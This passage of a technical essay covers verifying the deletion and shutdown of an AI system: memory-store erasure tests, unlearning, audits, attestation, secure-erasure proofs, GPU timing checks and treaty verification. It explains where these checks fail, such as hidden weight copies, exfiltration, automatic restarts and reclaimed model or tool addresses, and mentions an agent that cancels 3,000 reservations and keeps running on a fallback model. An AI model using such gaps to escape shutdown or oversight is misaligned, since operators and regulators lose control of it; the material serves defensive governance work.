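- other messages that contain the same information, such as the evidence in MEMCUT.

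An attacker can also still see that a forgotten memory existed and how many others came from it.

For the main test, the team planted 71 secrets in ten long conversations and had a 7-billion-parameter model write the memories. The team then told each system to forget the messages containing the secrets and searched everything a thief could obtain afterwards.

| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
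|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
| A separate key for each memory | 67 |
| Linera, counting only the three most similar inputs as parents | 13 |
| Linera, counting everything the model saw | 0 |

"Recovered" includes cases where the thief learned only the topic of the secret. But with separate keys, the exact secret was readable in a derived memory in 60 of the 67 cases. All 13 leaks in the third row revealed only the topic.

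The team also tried the delete command of mem0, a widely used memory program, which is closer to what an administrator would do. They searched for memories about three secrets and deleted all the ones they found. None of the remaining memories mentioned the secrets, but all three were still in the program's files, partly because mem0 keeps a history containing the text of deleted memories.

These results all concern removing particular facts. Linera can also remove everything stored about a user if the operator keeps separate secret numbers for each user, because destroying one user's numbers makes all of that user's memories unreadable. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger models may copy secrets more or less often. That would change the results for the other methods, but the proof for Linera does not depend on which model writes the memories.

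### The cost of forgetting too much

Linera also erases memories that have nothing to do with the forgotten message, simply because the model saw the message while writing them. Suppose users forget a fraction *p* of all turns at random, and the model wrote a memory from *f* turns, counting those behind any older summaries it read. The memory survives only if users keep all *f* turns. Each turn survives with probability 1 − *p*, so the memory survives with probability:

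(1 − *p*)^*f*

If users forget 1% of turns, a memory written from four turns survives with probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.961, so the system loses 3.9% of such memories. A memory written from 147 turns survives with probability 0.99¹⁴⁷ ≈ 0.228, so the system loses about 77% of those.

In the main test, the model summarised whole sessions and also read older summaries. Each memory depended on 181.5 turns on average, and forgetting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of the memories. Putting 181.5 into the formula gives 84%, but the number of turns varied widely, and memories written from few turns survive much more often. Averaging the formula over the actual numbers of turns gives 77.2%, closer to the observed 73.0%.

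Giving the model less to read at a time reduces the loss. The next table comes from a smaller test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The answer score, taken before any forgetting, measures how many words the model's answers shared with the correct ones.

| What the model read when writing | Memories lost at 1% forgotten | Memories lost at 10% forgotten | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0% | 18.6% | 23.5 |
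| 4 turns | 3.9% | 33.0% | 24.1 |
| 8 turns | 7.0% | 51.7% | 20.7 |
| 16 turns | 12.0% | 66.8% | 18.2 |
| A whole session and older summaries | 64.4% | 100% | 12.9 |

Short windows improved the answers in this test. That may not hold for every product, because an agent that sees four turns at a time can't write a useful summary of a user's year.

An operator that needs longer summaries can have the model rewrite them from the surviving messages. In the main test, forgetting 1% of turns cut the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting the memories of the 169 affected sessions took 19 minutes on one GPU and brought the score back to 27.9. An operator wiping the whole store can ignore the drop in score and skip the rewriting.

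### How much has to disappear

Ameur and colleagues' definition protects the content of a forgotten message. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020) propose a stricter one in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*. They compare the real world, in which a user gave an operator some data and later had it deleted, with an imaginary one in which she never gave it. The deletion succeeds if nobody can tell the two worlds apart by examining the operator's stored state and everything other people have seen.

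More exactly, let *D* be any test that someone might run on this information, with the answer 1 or 0. The definition requires that

|Pr(*D* = 1 in the real world) − Pr(*D* = 1 in the imaginary world)| ≤ *ε*

for some negligibly small *ε*. Derived memories have to go, because they would not exist in the imaginary world. Even an empty space between two files could break the rule if it shows that something used to be there. Linera would not meet this definition, since its records show that a forgotten memory existed.

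An operator also fails to meet the definition if it tells anyone else what the user said. When the booking agent passes her request to a restaurant, the restaurant knows something it would not know in the imaginary world, so no later deletion can satisfy the definition. Garg and colleagues offer a weaker definition for operators that share data but make reasonable efforts to pass on deletion requests.

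Godin and Lamontagne (2022), in *Deletion-Compliance in the Absence of Privacy*, object that the original definition mixes two separate things, deleting data and keeping it secret beforehand. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, agree that the definition is too strict, because it would rule out a public bulletin board. Under their alternative, the operator's state and future behaviour after a deletion must not depend on the user's data, except where that data has already affected other people. For example, if another user copied a post before it was deleted, the copy may stay.

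Cohen and colleagues' definition of deletion is the most realistic one for an operator to promise if its agents act in the outside world. The operator would have to delete the user's profile and everything the agent wrote from it, but wouldn't have to get a restaurant to delete a booking the agent had made. Garg and colleagues' stricter definition suits a private notebook that shares nothing.

All these definitions describe what an honest operator should do, but a user cannot use them to confirm that the operator has done it. Garg and colleagues point out that an operator cannot, in general, prove deletion to a user, because a dishonest operator could always have made a secret copy.

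### User data in the weights

Using a model does not change its weights, so a conversation affects them only if the operator later trains on it. If the operator does, deleting the conversation from the memory store does not remove what the model learned from it. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) explains that personal data is hard to locate and erase because a language model spreads what it learns across its parameters without links to particular training data.

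Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights contain personal data. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that they do not, because a model learns only statistical relationships between pieces of words. The European Data Protection Board says that a model trained on personal data can't always be considered anonymous, and that its operator must assess whether anyone could extract the data by means they are reasonably likely to use.

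The simplest solution is to keep user data out of the main weights from the start. The hypothetical operator could train each of its 40 customers' data into a separate adapter and delete that adapter when the customer leaves. The main weights would never have contained the data. But operators sometimes merge an adapter into a full set of weights so that the model runs faster, and the customer's data then remains in the merged file until the operator deletes that too.

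If only one employee of a customer wants her data removed, the operator can retrain the adapter without it. By the earlier estimate, training on a billion word-pieces takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about nine minutes on 2,000 GPUs that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If her data had been part of the original training set of, say, 15 trillion word-pieces, repeating that training would take about three months on the same machines. The operator would have to repeat it for each new request, unless it handled several requests together.

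Another precaution is to train with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise so that no one person's data has much effect on the result. For any possible set of outcomes *S*, it guarantees that

Pr(outcome in *S* with her data) ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr(outcome in *S* without it) + *δ*

and the same with the two cases exchanged. With *ε* = 0.1 and a tiny *δ*, her data can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%. Cohen and colleagues show that an operator that trains this way, and then deletes the training data, can meet their definition without changing the model when someone asks for deletion. The operator has to choose this method before training, and the noise usually makes the model less accurate.

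Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. Exact methods retrain all or part of the model without the data. Approximate methods adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability. They need much less computation, but according to Ohrimenko's review of earlier work, attackers may still be able to extract the data.

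Approximate unlearning is difficult to check because the ideal result is a model that behaves as if the operator had retrained it without the data. An operator that chose unlearning to avoid retraining has no retrained model to compare it with. The operator can question the adjusted model, but failing to get an answer doesn't prove that the information is gone, as the MEMCUT results showed for memory stores.

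Later changes to the weights can also undo unlearning. In 2024, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept on average 21% of the knowledge the methods were meant to remove, and 83% after the team compressed the weights to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to save memory. An operator should therefore repeat its tests on every compressed version, including any it sends to phones.

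An operator that erases the model's weights doesn't need unlearning. But if it retires the model and archives the weights, they still contain what the model learned from users' data. The operator should then avoid claiming that it has deleted all user data, and could say instead, "We erased all user profiles on 1 March. We trained the archived weights partly on users' conversations from 2025 and have not removed what the model learned from them."

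## Checking a shutdown from outside

When an operator says it erased every user profile on 1 March, it knows whether that is true, but its customers, regulator and former users have only its statement. They can ask for better evidence. The kinds of evidence differ mainly in whom or what an outsider still has to trust. The table lists them in order, starting with those that rely on trusting the operator, then other organisations, then hardware, and finally what inspectors see for themselves.

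| Evidence | What the outsider has to trust | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's statement | The operator | The operator has committed itself to a claim | Whether the claim is true |
| Logs | The operator's staff and software | The software recorded certain events | Events that nobody recorded |
| Signed deletion receipt | Whoever holds the signing key | The signer recorded a deletion | Whether the data is gone, and any other copies |
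| Independent audit | The auditor's skill and independence | What the auditor found, where it looked, on that date | Places the auditor didn't look |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's maker, and the chip's protection of its key | Which software one machine started | Other machines, and machines that are off |
| Proof of secure erasure | The device's memory size, and that it gets no help | The device's memory held only the checker's data at one moment | Disks, other devices and later reloading |
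| Physical inspection | The inspectors and their instruments | The machines they visited are off, gone or destroyed | Machines elsewhere |

Evidence lower in the table isn't always more useful. An inspector who finds a server unplugged doesn't have to take the operator's word that it is off, but learns nothing about what is on its disks.

### Logs and signed receipts

Suppose the invented operator deletes its 24 copies of the weights and its storage software writes 24 log entries. Anyone who could falsely claim the copies were deleted can often edit the log too. The software can make edits detectable by including in each entry a hash of the previous entry. If someone changes entry 7, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. If the operator also sends the newest hash to its regulator every day, the regulator can detect whether the operator has rewritten last week's entries.

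This protects entries only after the software has written them. It doesn't correct an entry that was false from the start, and a copy that an engineer made on an unlogged machine has no entry to protect.

A deletion receipt is a signed statement that data was deleted, for example that a storage provider deleted the file "weights-07" at 12:04 UTC on 1 March 2027. The provider signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those words, because changing even 12:04 to 12:05 would invalidate the signature.

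The receipt shows that the provider recorded a deletion, but copies may remain. The provider may sign it when the file is hidden, even though the bytes can stay in its systems for months, as they can under Google's published schedule. The receipt also does not cover a copy that someone downloaded on 28 February. In NIST's terms, it helps with verification (checking that the procedure ran) but not with validation (checking that the data is gone).

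Deletion receipts that the operator signs itself add little to its statement, except that it can't easily deny them later. If the storage provider signs them, the operator could present a false receipt only with the provider's help or a stolen signing key. The operator could also ask for a separate receipt at each stage: when the provider hides the file, when the recovery period ends, and when the provider destroys the encryption key. Even receipts for every stage of all 24 copies on the operator's list couldn't show that the list was complete.

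### Independent audits

An auditor can test whether a shutdown receipt is accurate. The auditor can read the storage listings, try to restore a backup, send requests to the system's old address and interview engineers separately.

Auditors often examine a sample, which is a good way to find common errors in a company's accounts but a bad way to find one surviving file. Suppose the operator has 400 storage accounts and 4 of them still hold a copy of the weights. An auditor who examines 40 accounts at random misses all four with probability

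(360 × 359 × 358 × 357) / (400 × 399 × 398 × 397) ≈ 0.66

Examining 300 accounts lowers the probability to about 0.004. The auditor should therefore search every account for weights and use sampling only for less important items, such as old logs.

Even a complete search covers only the accounts the auditor knows about, and comparing two independent searches can only estimate what both missed. The operator also usually chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator can avoid that problem by appointing the auditor.

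### Hardware attestation

With attestation, the outsider relies on a chip instead of an auditor. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes how this works on a computer with a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. The computer starts from a small piece of code that nobody can change. That code computes a hash of the next program and stores it in the security chip before handing over control. Each program does the same for the next, until the core of the operating system is running. The chip can then sign the stored hashes, and the outsider compares them with the hashes of the software that should be there.

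A valid signature shows that a particular machine started particular software. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using protected areas on AI chips to confirm that the model a developer deploys is the one that evaluators tested. After a shutdown, an outsider wants to know that a machine is *not* running a certain model. The absence of that model's hash is weak evidence, since a compressed copy has a different hash. It is better to ask for proof that the machine runs only software from an approved list.

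Attestation can't show that a machine is off, because a machine without power can't sign anything. A broken network cable could also explain the lack of a response.

The outsider also has to trust that nobody has extracted the chip's key, even though the operator keeps the chip in its own building. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers have repeatedly broken the protected environments on Intel and AMD processors, and that Nvidia does not promise protection against advanced physical attacks. It adds that even Nvidia's H100, a high-end AI chip, has no tamper-proof log of its own use. Attestation is easier to secure on simple devices. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) used a formally verified attestation system to prove remotely that a small device had updated, reset or erased itself.

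### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure doesn't require a secret key inside the device. It relies on the fact that a memory full of one thing has no room for anything else. Perito and Tsudik designed it for cheap devices such as sensors, and their basic version has four steps:

1. The checker generates as much random data as the device has writable memory, and sends it.
2. A small program in the device's read-only memory writes this data over everything else.
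3. When all the data has arrived, the device sends it back.
4. The checker compares the answer with its own copy.

Suppose the memory holds *n* bits and the device secretly keeps *s* bits of old data. It then has only *n* − *s* bits in which to store the random data, so it can produce at most 2^(*n* − *s*) different answers. There are 2^*n* equally likely correct answers, so the device answers correctly with probability at most 2^−*s*, whatever software it runs. If it keeps 10 bytes, or 80 bits, its chance is about 1 in 10^24.

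Sending everything back takes a long time on a slow connection, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device return a digest, a short, fixed-length number that depends on all the data. Computing the digest requires a key, which is the last part of the data to arrive, so the device must store everything else before it can start. With an ordinary digest, the device could compute the number piece by piece as the data arrived, without ever storing it all.

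*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as successful if, at some step of the exchange, a variable in the checker's memory equals a variable in the device's memory that is as large as the device's whole writable memory. This guarantees erasure only at that moment. The device may have sent its old contents elsewhere before the check, and somebody could load them again afterwards.

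### Later versions

The 2010 protocol doesn't depend on precise timing, but later ones do, mostly because their designers wanted to send less data. Some protocols, starting in 2011, have the device fill its own memory with a long series of values computed from a short random number, where each value depends on earlier ones. The checker then requests a few of the values and allows too little time to recompute them, so the device can answer in time only if it stored them.

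Until 2019, all these protocols relied on the device being able to communicate only with the checker. That is hard to ensure for a wireless device, which might get its answers from a distant computer. Newer versions measure the time between each question and its answer. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 metres in 100 nanoseconds, so an answer that arrives within 100 nanoseconds of the question came from at most about 15 metres away.

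*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three small microcontrollers, with a laptop about a metre away as the checker. These are some of its results for 8 KB of memory on the fastest chip, using each protocol's quickest digest function.

| Protocol | What the checker sends | Share of memory it guarantees erased | Time |
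|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik, 2010 | Random data as large as the memory | All | 23.2 seconds |
| Self-filling, 2011 | A short random number | All | 1.9 seconds |
| Faster self-filling, 2014 | A short random number | 1/32 | 1.3 seconds |
| Self-filling with 71 timed questions, 2024 | A short random number and the questions | 90% | 7.2 seconds |

The 2011 protocol did well here because the memory was tiny, and its computing time grows with the square of the memory size. Gil-Pons and colleagues also point out that the security argument for the 2010 digest is informal, whereas the other three protocols have formal proofs.

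The protocol uses 71 questions because of roughly this calculation. If a device lacks a tenth of the data and each question concerns a random part of it, the device can answer one question with probability 0.9 and all 71 with probability 0.9^71, or about 0.0006. This is below the protocol's limit of 1 in 1,000. Guaranteeing 99% of the memory would take hundreds of questions.

A similar technique called a proof of space, which some cryptocurrencies use, shows that a computer has reserved a certain amount of storage. It is a poor substitute because, according to *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), existing versions need much more memory than they can prove is in use, so a large part of the device might not have been erased.

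A proof of secure erasure is only as good as its assumptions:

- The checker knows how much writable memory the device has, including memory that its normal software can't address.
- Nobody has modified the hardware.
- The device gets no outside help during the check, or the timing is strict enough to rule it out.
- The random data is new and unpredictable.
- In the timed versions, the checker knows how fast the device could possibly answer.

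The first assumption is a problem for flash drives, which have spare blocks that a computer can't address. Gil-Pons and colleagues also distinguish this kind of erasure from permanent destruction, which, unlike a proof of secure erasure, is meant to withstand forensic examination of the hardware.

### Timing the answer on a GPU

The same idea might show that a GPU no longer holds a model. Suppose a GPU has 80 GB of memory and can read it at 3,350 GB per second, roughly the figures for an H100. The checker fills the memory with random data, then sends a new key and asks for a digest of everything. Reading all the data once takes

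80 / 3,350 ≈ 0.024 seconds, or 24 milliseconds

Now suppose that half the memory still holds part of a model. The other 40 GB of random data has to be somewhere else, such as the server's main memory, and the GPU has to fetch it over a link that carries 64 GB per second:

40 / 64 = 0.625 seconds, or 625 milliseconds

A checker that requires an answer within 100 milliseconds can easily tell these cases apart. The link can carry only 6.4 GB in that time, so a correct answer shows that the GPU held at least 73.6 GB of the random data. That leaves no room for half of the 140 GB model, but the 4 GB phone model would fit, so ruling that out would require a shorter deadline.

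These times leave out the work of computing the digest, so real answers take longer. Monfared and colleagues timed answers on an H100 with 60 GB of random data, held either in the GPU's own memory or in the server's main memory. The gap between the two was more than 350 milliseconds over 550 measurements, and they could still distinguish the two cases when they ran the test remotely. Dividing 60 GB by 64 GB per second gives a gap of about 940 milliseconds, so a checker should time honest answers on the same kind of machine before choosing a deadline.

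Monfared and colleagues then ran language models on the GPU during the test. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, needed so much memory that it pushed some of the random data out, and the answers became visibly slower. Smaller models fitted beside the data and caused much less delay. The test therefore detects a model only if the random data leaves no room for it. To check a shutdown this way, the checker would have to fill almost all of the GPU's memory.

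The other three tests give the GPU a calculation and check whether it takes longer than usual, which suggests that something else is running. One uses puzzles that a computer can solve only by trial and error, another uses long calculations whose steps must happen in order, and the third uses the large matrix multiplications that AI models also depend on. On both GPUs tested, running a language model at the same time delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. These tests also slowed the models and increased power use, while the memory test used little extra power but occupied most of the GPU's memory.

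Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as indications rather than proof, and they did not measure how often the tests give a wrong result. Even a low error rate could cause many false alarms in a large cluster, because their memory test runs at random intervals averaging one minute, or about 1,440 times a day. If it wrongly raised an alarm once in 1,000 tests, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would produce about 1,440 false alarms a day.

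A correct answer also provides no evidence about the rest of the server. The 140 GB file could still be on disk, and the GPU could load it again within minutes. To cover the whole server, the checker would have to fill the main memory and the disks as well. Filling 30 TB of disks at 5 GB per second would take 100 minutes, and the checker still couldn't fill the spare blocks on flash drives.

### Proposals for international agreements

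Researchers have studied how governments could check each other's AI data centres under a treaty. Most of this work concerns limits on training powerful models, but some of it would also help show that a declared cluster is off, is empty, or no longer runs a given model.

A cluster's shutdown is the easiest to verify. Scher and Thiergart propose unplugging the data centre from its main and backup power, then checking its power draw and perhaps its heat from outside. If other customers need the building, the operator could unplug only the AI servers and let inspectors or cameras confirm it, for example by stacking the chips on a table instead of leaving them in racks. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, recommend switching hardware off wherever other methods leave doubt, and continuously checking that it stays off. They consider the complete shutdown of a known facility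 reliable even in the worst case.

Power readings have limited precision, however. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW, or 1 kW per GPU. If the facility still draws 50 kW for lighting and security equipment, an outsider can't rule out that 50 GPUs are running. At two GPUs per instance, that is enough for 25 instances of the invented model. Inspectors can check by going inside.

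These proposals concentrate on what chips compute, but showing that the cluster is empty requires checking what its disks hold. Inspectors can probably get the simplest and most convincing evidence by recording each drive's serial number, comparing the list with purchase records, and watching the operator shred the drives.

The hardest case is a cluster that keeps working but must no longer run one particular model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six kinds of check, which they call layers, that could support each other:

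- security features built into AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips, to compare it with what the operator declared;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power, to test whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- the work of national intelligence agencies.

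Each layer might reveal a banned model in a different way. A chip's records could identify the weights it loaded, for example, while an engineer could tell an inspector about the model. But thorough checks can expose secrets, because an inspector who can read every weights file to look for the banned one can also steal the others. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the trade-off between transparency and security. Their solution is a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust, where software compares the records without showing them to either side.

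The estimates of readiness vary with the task.

| Method | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Unplug a data centre and check that it is off | High feasibility, under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves | High feasibility, under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Protected areas on chips that run only approved programs | Medium feasibility, 1–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
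| A secure processor beside each AI chip, in a tamper-proof box | Medium feasibility, 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium feasibility, 1–6 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Little preparation needed, but uncertain effectiveness | Baker and colleagues |
| Chip features, network devices and sensors | Probably possible to evade until research advances | Baker and colleagues |
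| Rules on what data centres compute | Not verifiable today; verifiable after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of their ratings and call the assumptions behind them very optimistic. The ratings assume political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. "High" means only that they know of no major technical obstacle. Even so, the gap between the first row and the last suggests that a government that needs certainty soon can get it by having a cluster switched off, but not by letting it run under supervision.

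### Why no test can exclude a hidden copy

Testing the machines that checkers can examine cannot reveal whether someone has kept a copy of the weights elsewhere. Suppose two operators pass every check. Their receipts are valid, their GPUs respond on time, and inspectors have watched them shred the disks. But at one of them, an employee copied the weights to a portable drive the week before and took it home. Every machine the checkers can examine is in the same state in both cases, so every test of those machines gives the same result.

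The argument works because copying ordinary data does not change the original. Copying may leave other traces, such as a log entry or a burst of network traffic, and investigators should look for them. But these records may be incomplete, so the lack of a trace doesn't prove that nobody made a copy. Garg and colleagues made the same point about deleted user data. Harack and colleagues call it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied data. More generally, they note that a state can prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one.

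Searching for hidden computing facilities helps only with large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, mainly because satellite images show their cooling equipment. A facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks ordinary. If the owner is actively hiding it, outsiders can't rule out even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But the invented model runs on two GPUs, which draw about as much power as an electric kettle. A search that can find the site of a large training run has almost no chance of finding one running copy of a model, and even less chance of finding a copy stored on a drive.

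Evidence from people can reduce the doubt without removing it. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the operator kept a secret copy. If five employees would have to know about it, and each would independently report it with probability 20%, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.8^5, or about 33%. When nobody reports anything, the probability of a secret copy falls to

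(0.1 × 0.33) / (0.1 × 0.33 + 0.9) ≈ 3.5%

The probability of secret activity falls to about 0.1% if 20 people would have to know about it, but is still 8% if only one would. The absence of whistleblowers is therefore much stronger evidence against a secret training programme, which needs a large staff, than against a secret copy, which needs one person.

### Certified deletion

Copying data leaves no trace, except when the data is in quantum form. A single particle of light can carry a 0 or a 1 in either of two ways, called bases. Measuring the particle in the basis used to encode the bit reveals it, while measuring in the other basis gives a random result and destroys the bit. Nobody can make a perfect copy of the particle first, because quantum physics does not allow an unknown state to be copied.

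In 2020 Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam used this to design encryption with certified deletion. The sender uses the first basis to encode the information needed to read a message, and mixes in test bits encoded in the second, without revealing which particles are which. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle in the second basis and reports the results. This destroys the message and produces the right values for the test bits, which the sender checks. A recipient who had measured everything in the first basis to keep the message would have to guess the test bits. With 100 test bits, the chance of success is about 1 in 10^30. After a correct report, the recipient can't read the message even if they later obtain the key.

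This can't help with today's models. To run a model, a GPU needs the weights as ordinary numbers, and a certificate can't cover copies of those numbers that someone has made since training.

### Making a hidden copy hard to use

One reply to the problem of hidden copies is that most do little harm unless someone can run them, which takes computing power. Computing power is easier to monitor than files because it comes from a limited number of physical chips. Harack and colleagues explain that the more of a known supply of chips an operator can account for, the fewer remain for hidden work. They add that secretly manufactured chips would make this calculation unreliable.

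Suppose the operator has 1,000 GPUs and inspectors can account for 98% of their working time. The remaining 2% is equivalent to 20 GPUs, enough to run 10 instances of the invented model. If each instance could serve 100 people at once, a hidden service could reach 1,000 people at a time, far too few for the operator's million users. Inspections could reduce that number further.

Penalties can deter a company even if it is unlikely to be caught. At the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum of $20 million a day, a company that secretly ran a banned model for 30 days could be fined up to $600 million. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be up to $30 million, probably more than a small service could earn. Fines are a much weaker deterrent against a thief nobody can identify or a foreign government.

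This reply works best when the danger comes from large-scale use. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, which covers training powerful models and deploying them on a mass scale. If the operator shut the model down because it could break into banks, a single instance on two GPUs might do serious damage.

For a model like that, the operator has to prevent copying before any shutdown. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a well-guarded, closely monitored data centre, and they mention limiting how much data can leave. At the earlier rate of 500,000 answers per gigabyte, a limit of 1 GB a day would let the operator send half a million answers daily, but the 140 GB file would take at least 140 days to copy out. The limit gives outsiders some reason to believe that no copy got out if inspectors have confirmed that it has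 been in force since training, but not if the operator introduced it on the day of the shutdown.

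## Keeping the system off and writing the closing statement

A system can pass every check on the day of its shutdown and be running again a week later, although nobody decided to restart it. Operators use software that repairs their services after accidents, and this software also restarts services that were stopped deliberately. Customers' programs also keep calling the old service's address, which a stranger may take over.

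### Software that replaces missing instances

Engineers who terminate a rented machine on Amazon's cloud sometimes find that another of the same type has started automatically. AWS's *Why did an EC2 instance that I terminated automatically re-launch?* traces this to settings that keep a certain amount of capacity running. One is an Auto Scaling group, which can launch a replacement when a machine goes out of service. Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service for running applications, usually creates such a group by default, so an operator can have one without knowing it. Terminating the machine doesn't remove the group, so the operator has to delete the group itself.

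Controllers in Kubernetes, which many companies use to run software across multiple machines, work similarly. A controller with a target of 20 model instances replaces every instance that an engineer shuts down until somebody sets the target to zero.

Many teams store the intended settings in files and use a program such as Argo CD to compare them with what is running. According to CNCF's *Solving configuration drift using GitOps with Argo CD* (2020), the program marks any difference as "out-of-sync" and can correct it automatically. An engineer who sets the controller's target to zero by hand may therefore find it back at 20. The operator should change the stored files first, confirm that the target is zero, and only then end the instances.

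This kind of restart shows up as a new machine that nobody requested. A scaling group's activity history lists the machines it launched, but only for one region at a time, so an engineer looking at the wrong region won't see them. In the forum thread *Instance re-launch after termination*, Adi could find no scaling group or fleet request to explain a returning machine. A reply suggests searching the account's log for RunInstances and CreateFleet, the two commands that usually create machines. The operator can set an alarm on both commands before the shutdown.

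### Deletions undone by a restore

Suppose the user who booked the restaurant table deletes her profile on 1 March. In April, engineers discover that a fault has been corrupting the memory store for weeks, and they restore the backup from 28 February. That backup is older than her request, so it has no deletion marker. Her profile becomes active again, including the line about meat.

The operator can prevent this by keeping a list of deletions and replaying it on every restored copy. *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the European Data Protection Board, similarly says that when altering a backup is unwise, organisations should keep track of erasure requests and comply with them on restored systems. Half of the data protection authorities that responded had concerns about how organisations delete data from backups. Many organisations had no specific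 procedure and waited for backups to expire or be overwritten. The survey can't show how common the problem is, because only 764 of the 7,943 organisations contacted answered.

Replaying the deletion list works only if the operator stores it outside the backups, because a restore would otherwise bring back an old list without the recent entries. Each entry needs an account number, the time of the request and what to delete, including anything the system wrote from that data. The operator has to keep the entry until the last backup containing the profile expires. The operator must also finish the replay before any agent can read the restored store. Otherwise, an agent could use the deleted profile to write a new memory that the list doesn't cover.

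The operator can find missed deletions by searching the restored store for every account number on the list. It can also plant a dummy profile, delete it on 1 March and then search for it every day. If the dummy reappears, somebody has restored a backup without replaying the list.

The list should also include cancelled schedules, because restoring the scheduler database would bring back the user's morning restaurant check, which would run again the next day.

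### Customers' fallback models

A customer's program may contain a list of models to try in order. When the operator's router refuses a request, the program sends the same instructions to the next model, which might belong to another company. This is useful if the program writes product descriptions, but it could also let the agent that cancelled 3,000 reservations keep running on another model.

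If the next model on a customer's fallback list is also the operator's, the operator will see the customer's use of it jump within minutes of the withdrawal. If it belongs to another company, the operator has only indirect evidence of the switch. For example, a customer whose program gets 5,000 refusals a day but who never complains probably has a fallback, and the operator should ask which model the customer now uses.

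The operator should answer requests for the old model with an error message that the model has been permanently withdrawn, rather than silently redirecting them to a newer one. It should also ask all 40 customers to check their lists. A customer running a harmful agent also has to delete the agent's instructions and revoke its credentials.

### The watchTowr study of abandoned storage

Amazon's storage service, S3, keeps files in containers called buckets, and a bucket's name forms part of its web address. Traditionally, all customers have shared one set of names. If an operator deletes a bucket, anyone can create one with the same name, and programs that still use the old address will get whatever files the new owner puts there.

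The security company watchTowr tested how often programs still use such addresses. Starting in November 2024, its researchers searched software and documents for references to deleted buckets, concentrating on governments, large companies and major open-source projects. They found about 150 and registered the names themselves. They recorded which files each visitor requested and from what internet address, without supplying any harmful files.

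watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later*, published in February 2025, reports more than 8 million requests in two months, at a cost of a little over $400. They came from government and military networks in several countries, banks, universities and some of the largest US companies. The programs were requesting software updates, complete disk images for virtual machines, and settings for the devices that control access to company networks. More than a million requests were for files that list the components a program needs when developers build it.

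Some of the bucket names had been out of use for years. Almost 3,000 internet addresses requested files for Houseparty, a social app that closed in 2021. Another bucket still received requests although its former owner had removed it from the project's instructions in March 2015.

These numbers count requests, not machines that an attacker could have taken over. Some requests may have come from automated crawlers. watchTowr also sells a service that looks for this kind of weakness. The researchers found that many programs did not check for a cryptographic signature on what they downloaded, but that two common Linux update tools, apt and yum, did, so they would have rejected a false update even from the right address.

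### Model files and agent tools at fixed addresses

The same weakness affects model files. Developers usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by the author's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could register the name of an author who had deleted their account. Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues still offered some models under such names. Saraf and Balassiano registered one name from each catalogue and uploaded a model with hidden code under each. When they deployed these models through the two companies' services, the code gave them access to the machines running the models. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under names anyone could claim.

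A request for a model whose author has left Hugging Face normally fails with error 404, which somebody is likely to notice. The author's departure is harder to notice if the model was first transferred to a new owner, because Hugging Face then redirects requests to the new name with code 307 and they keep working. If a stranger later registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same request fetches the stranger's model. Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now checks its catalogue for such models every day.

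An agent that downloads its tools from a fixed address is probably at greater risk, because it may hold credentials. Suppose the invented operator deletes the bucket that holds the tools it published for its customers' agents. A stranger could then claim the bucket's name and supply a booking tool that also copies each agent's keys. The phones are also exposed, because some of the 6,000 that were offline on day 30 will reconnect months later and may request the 4 GB model from its old address.

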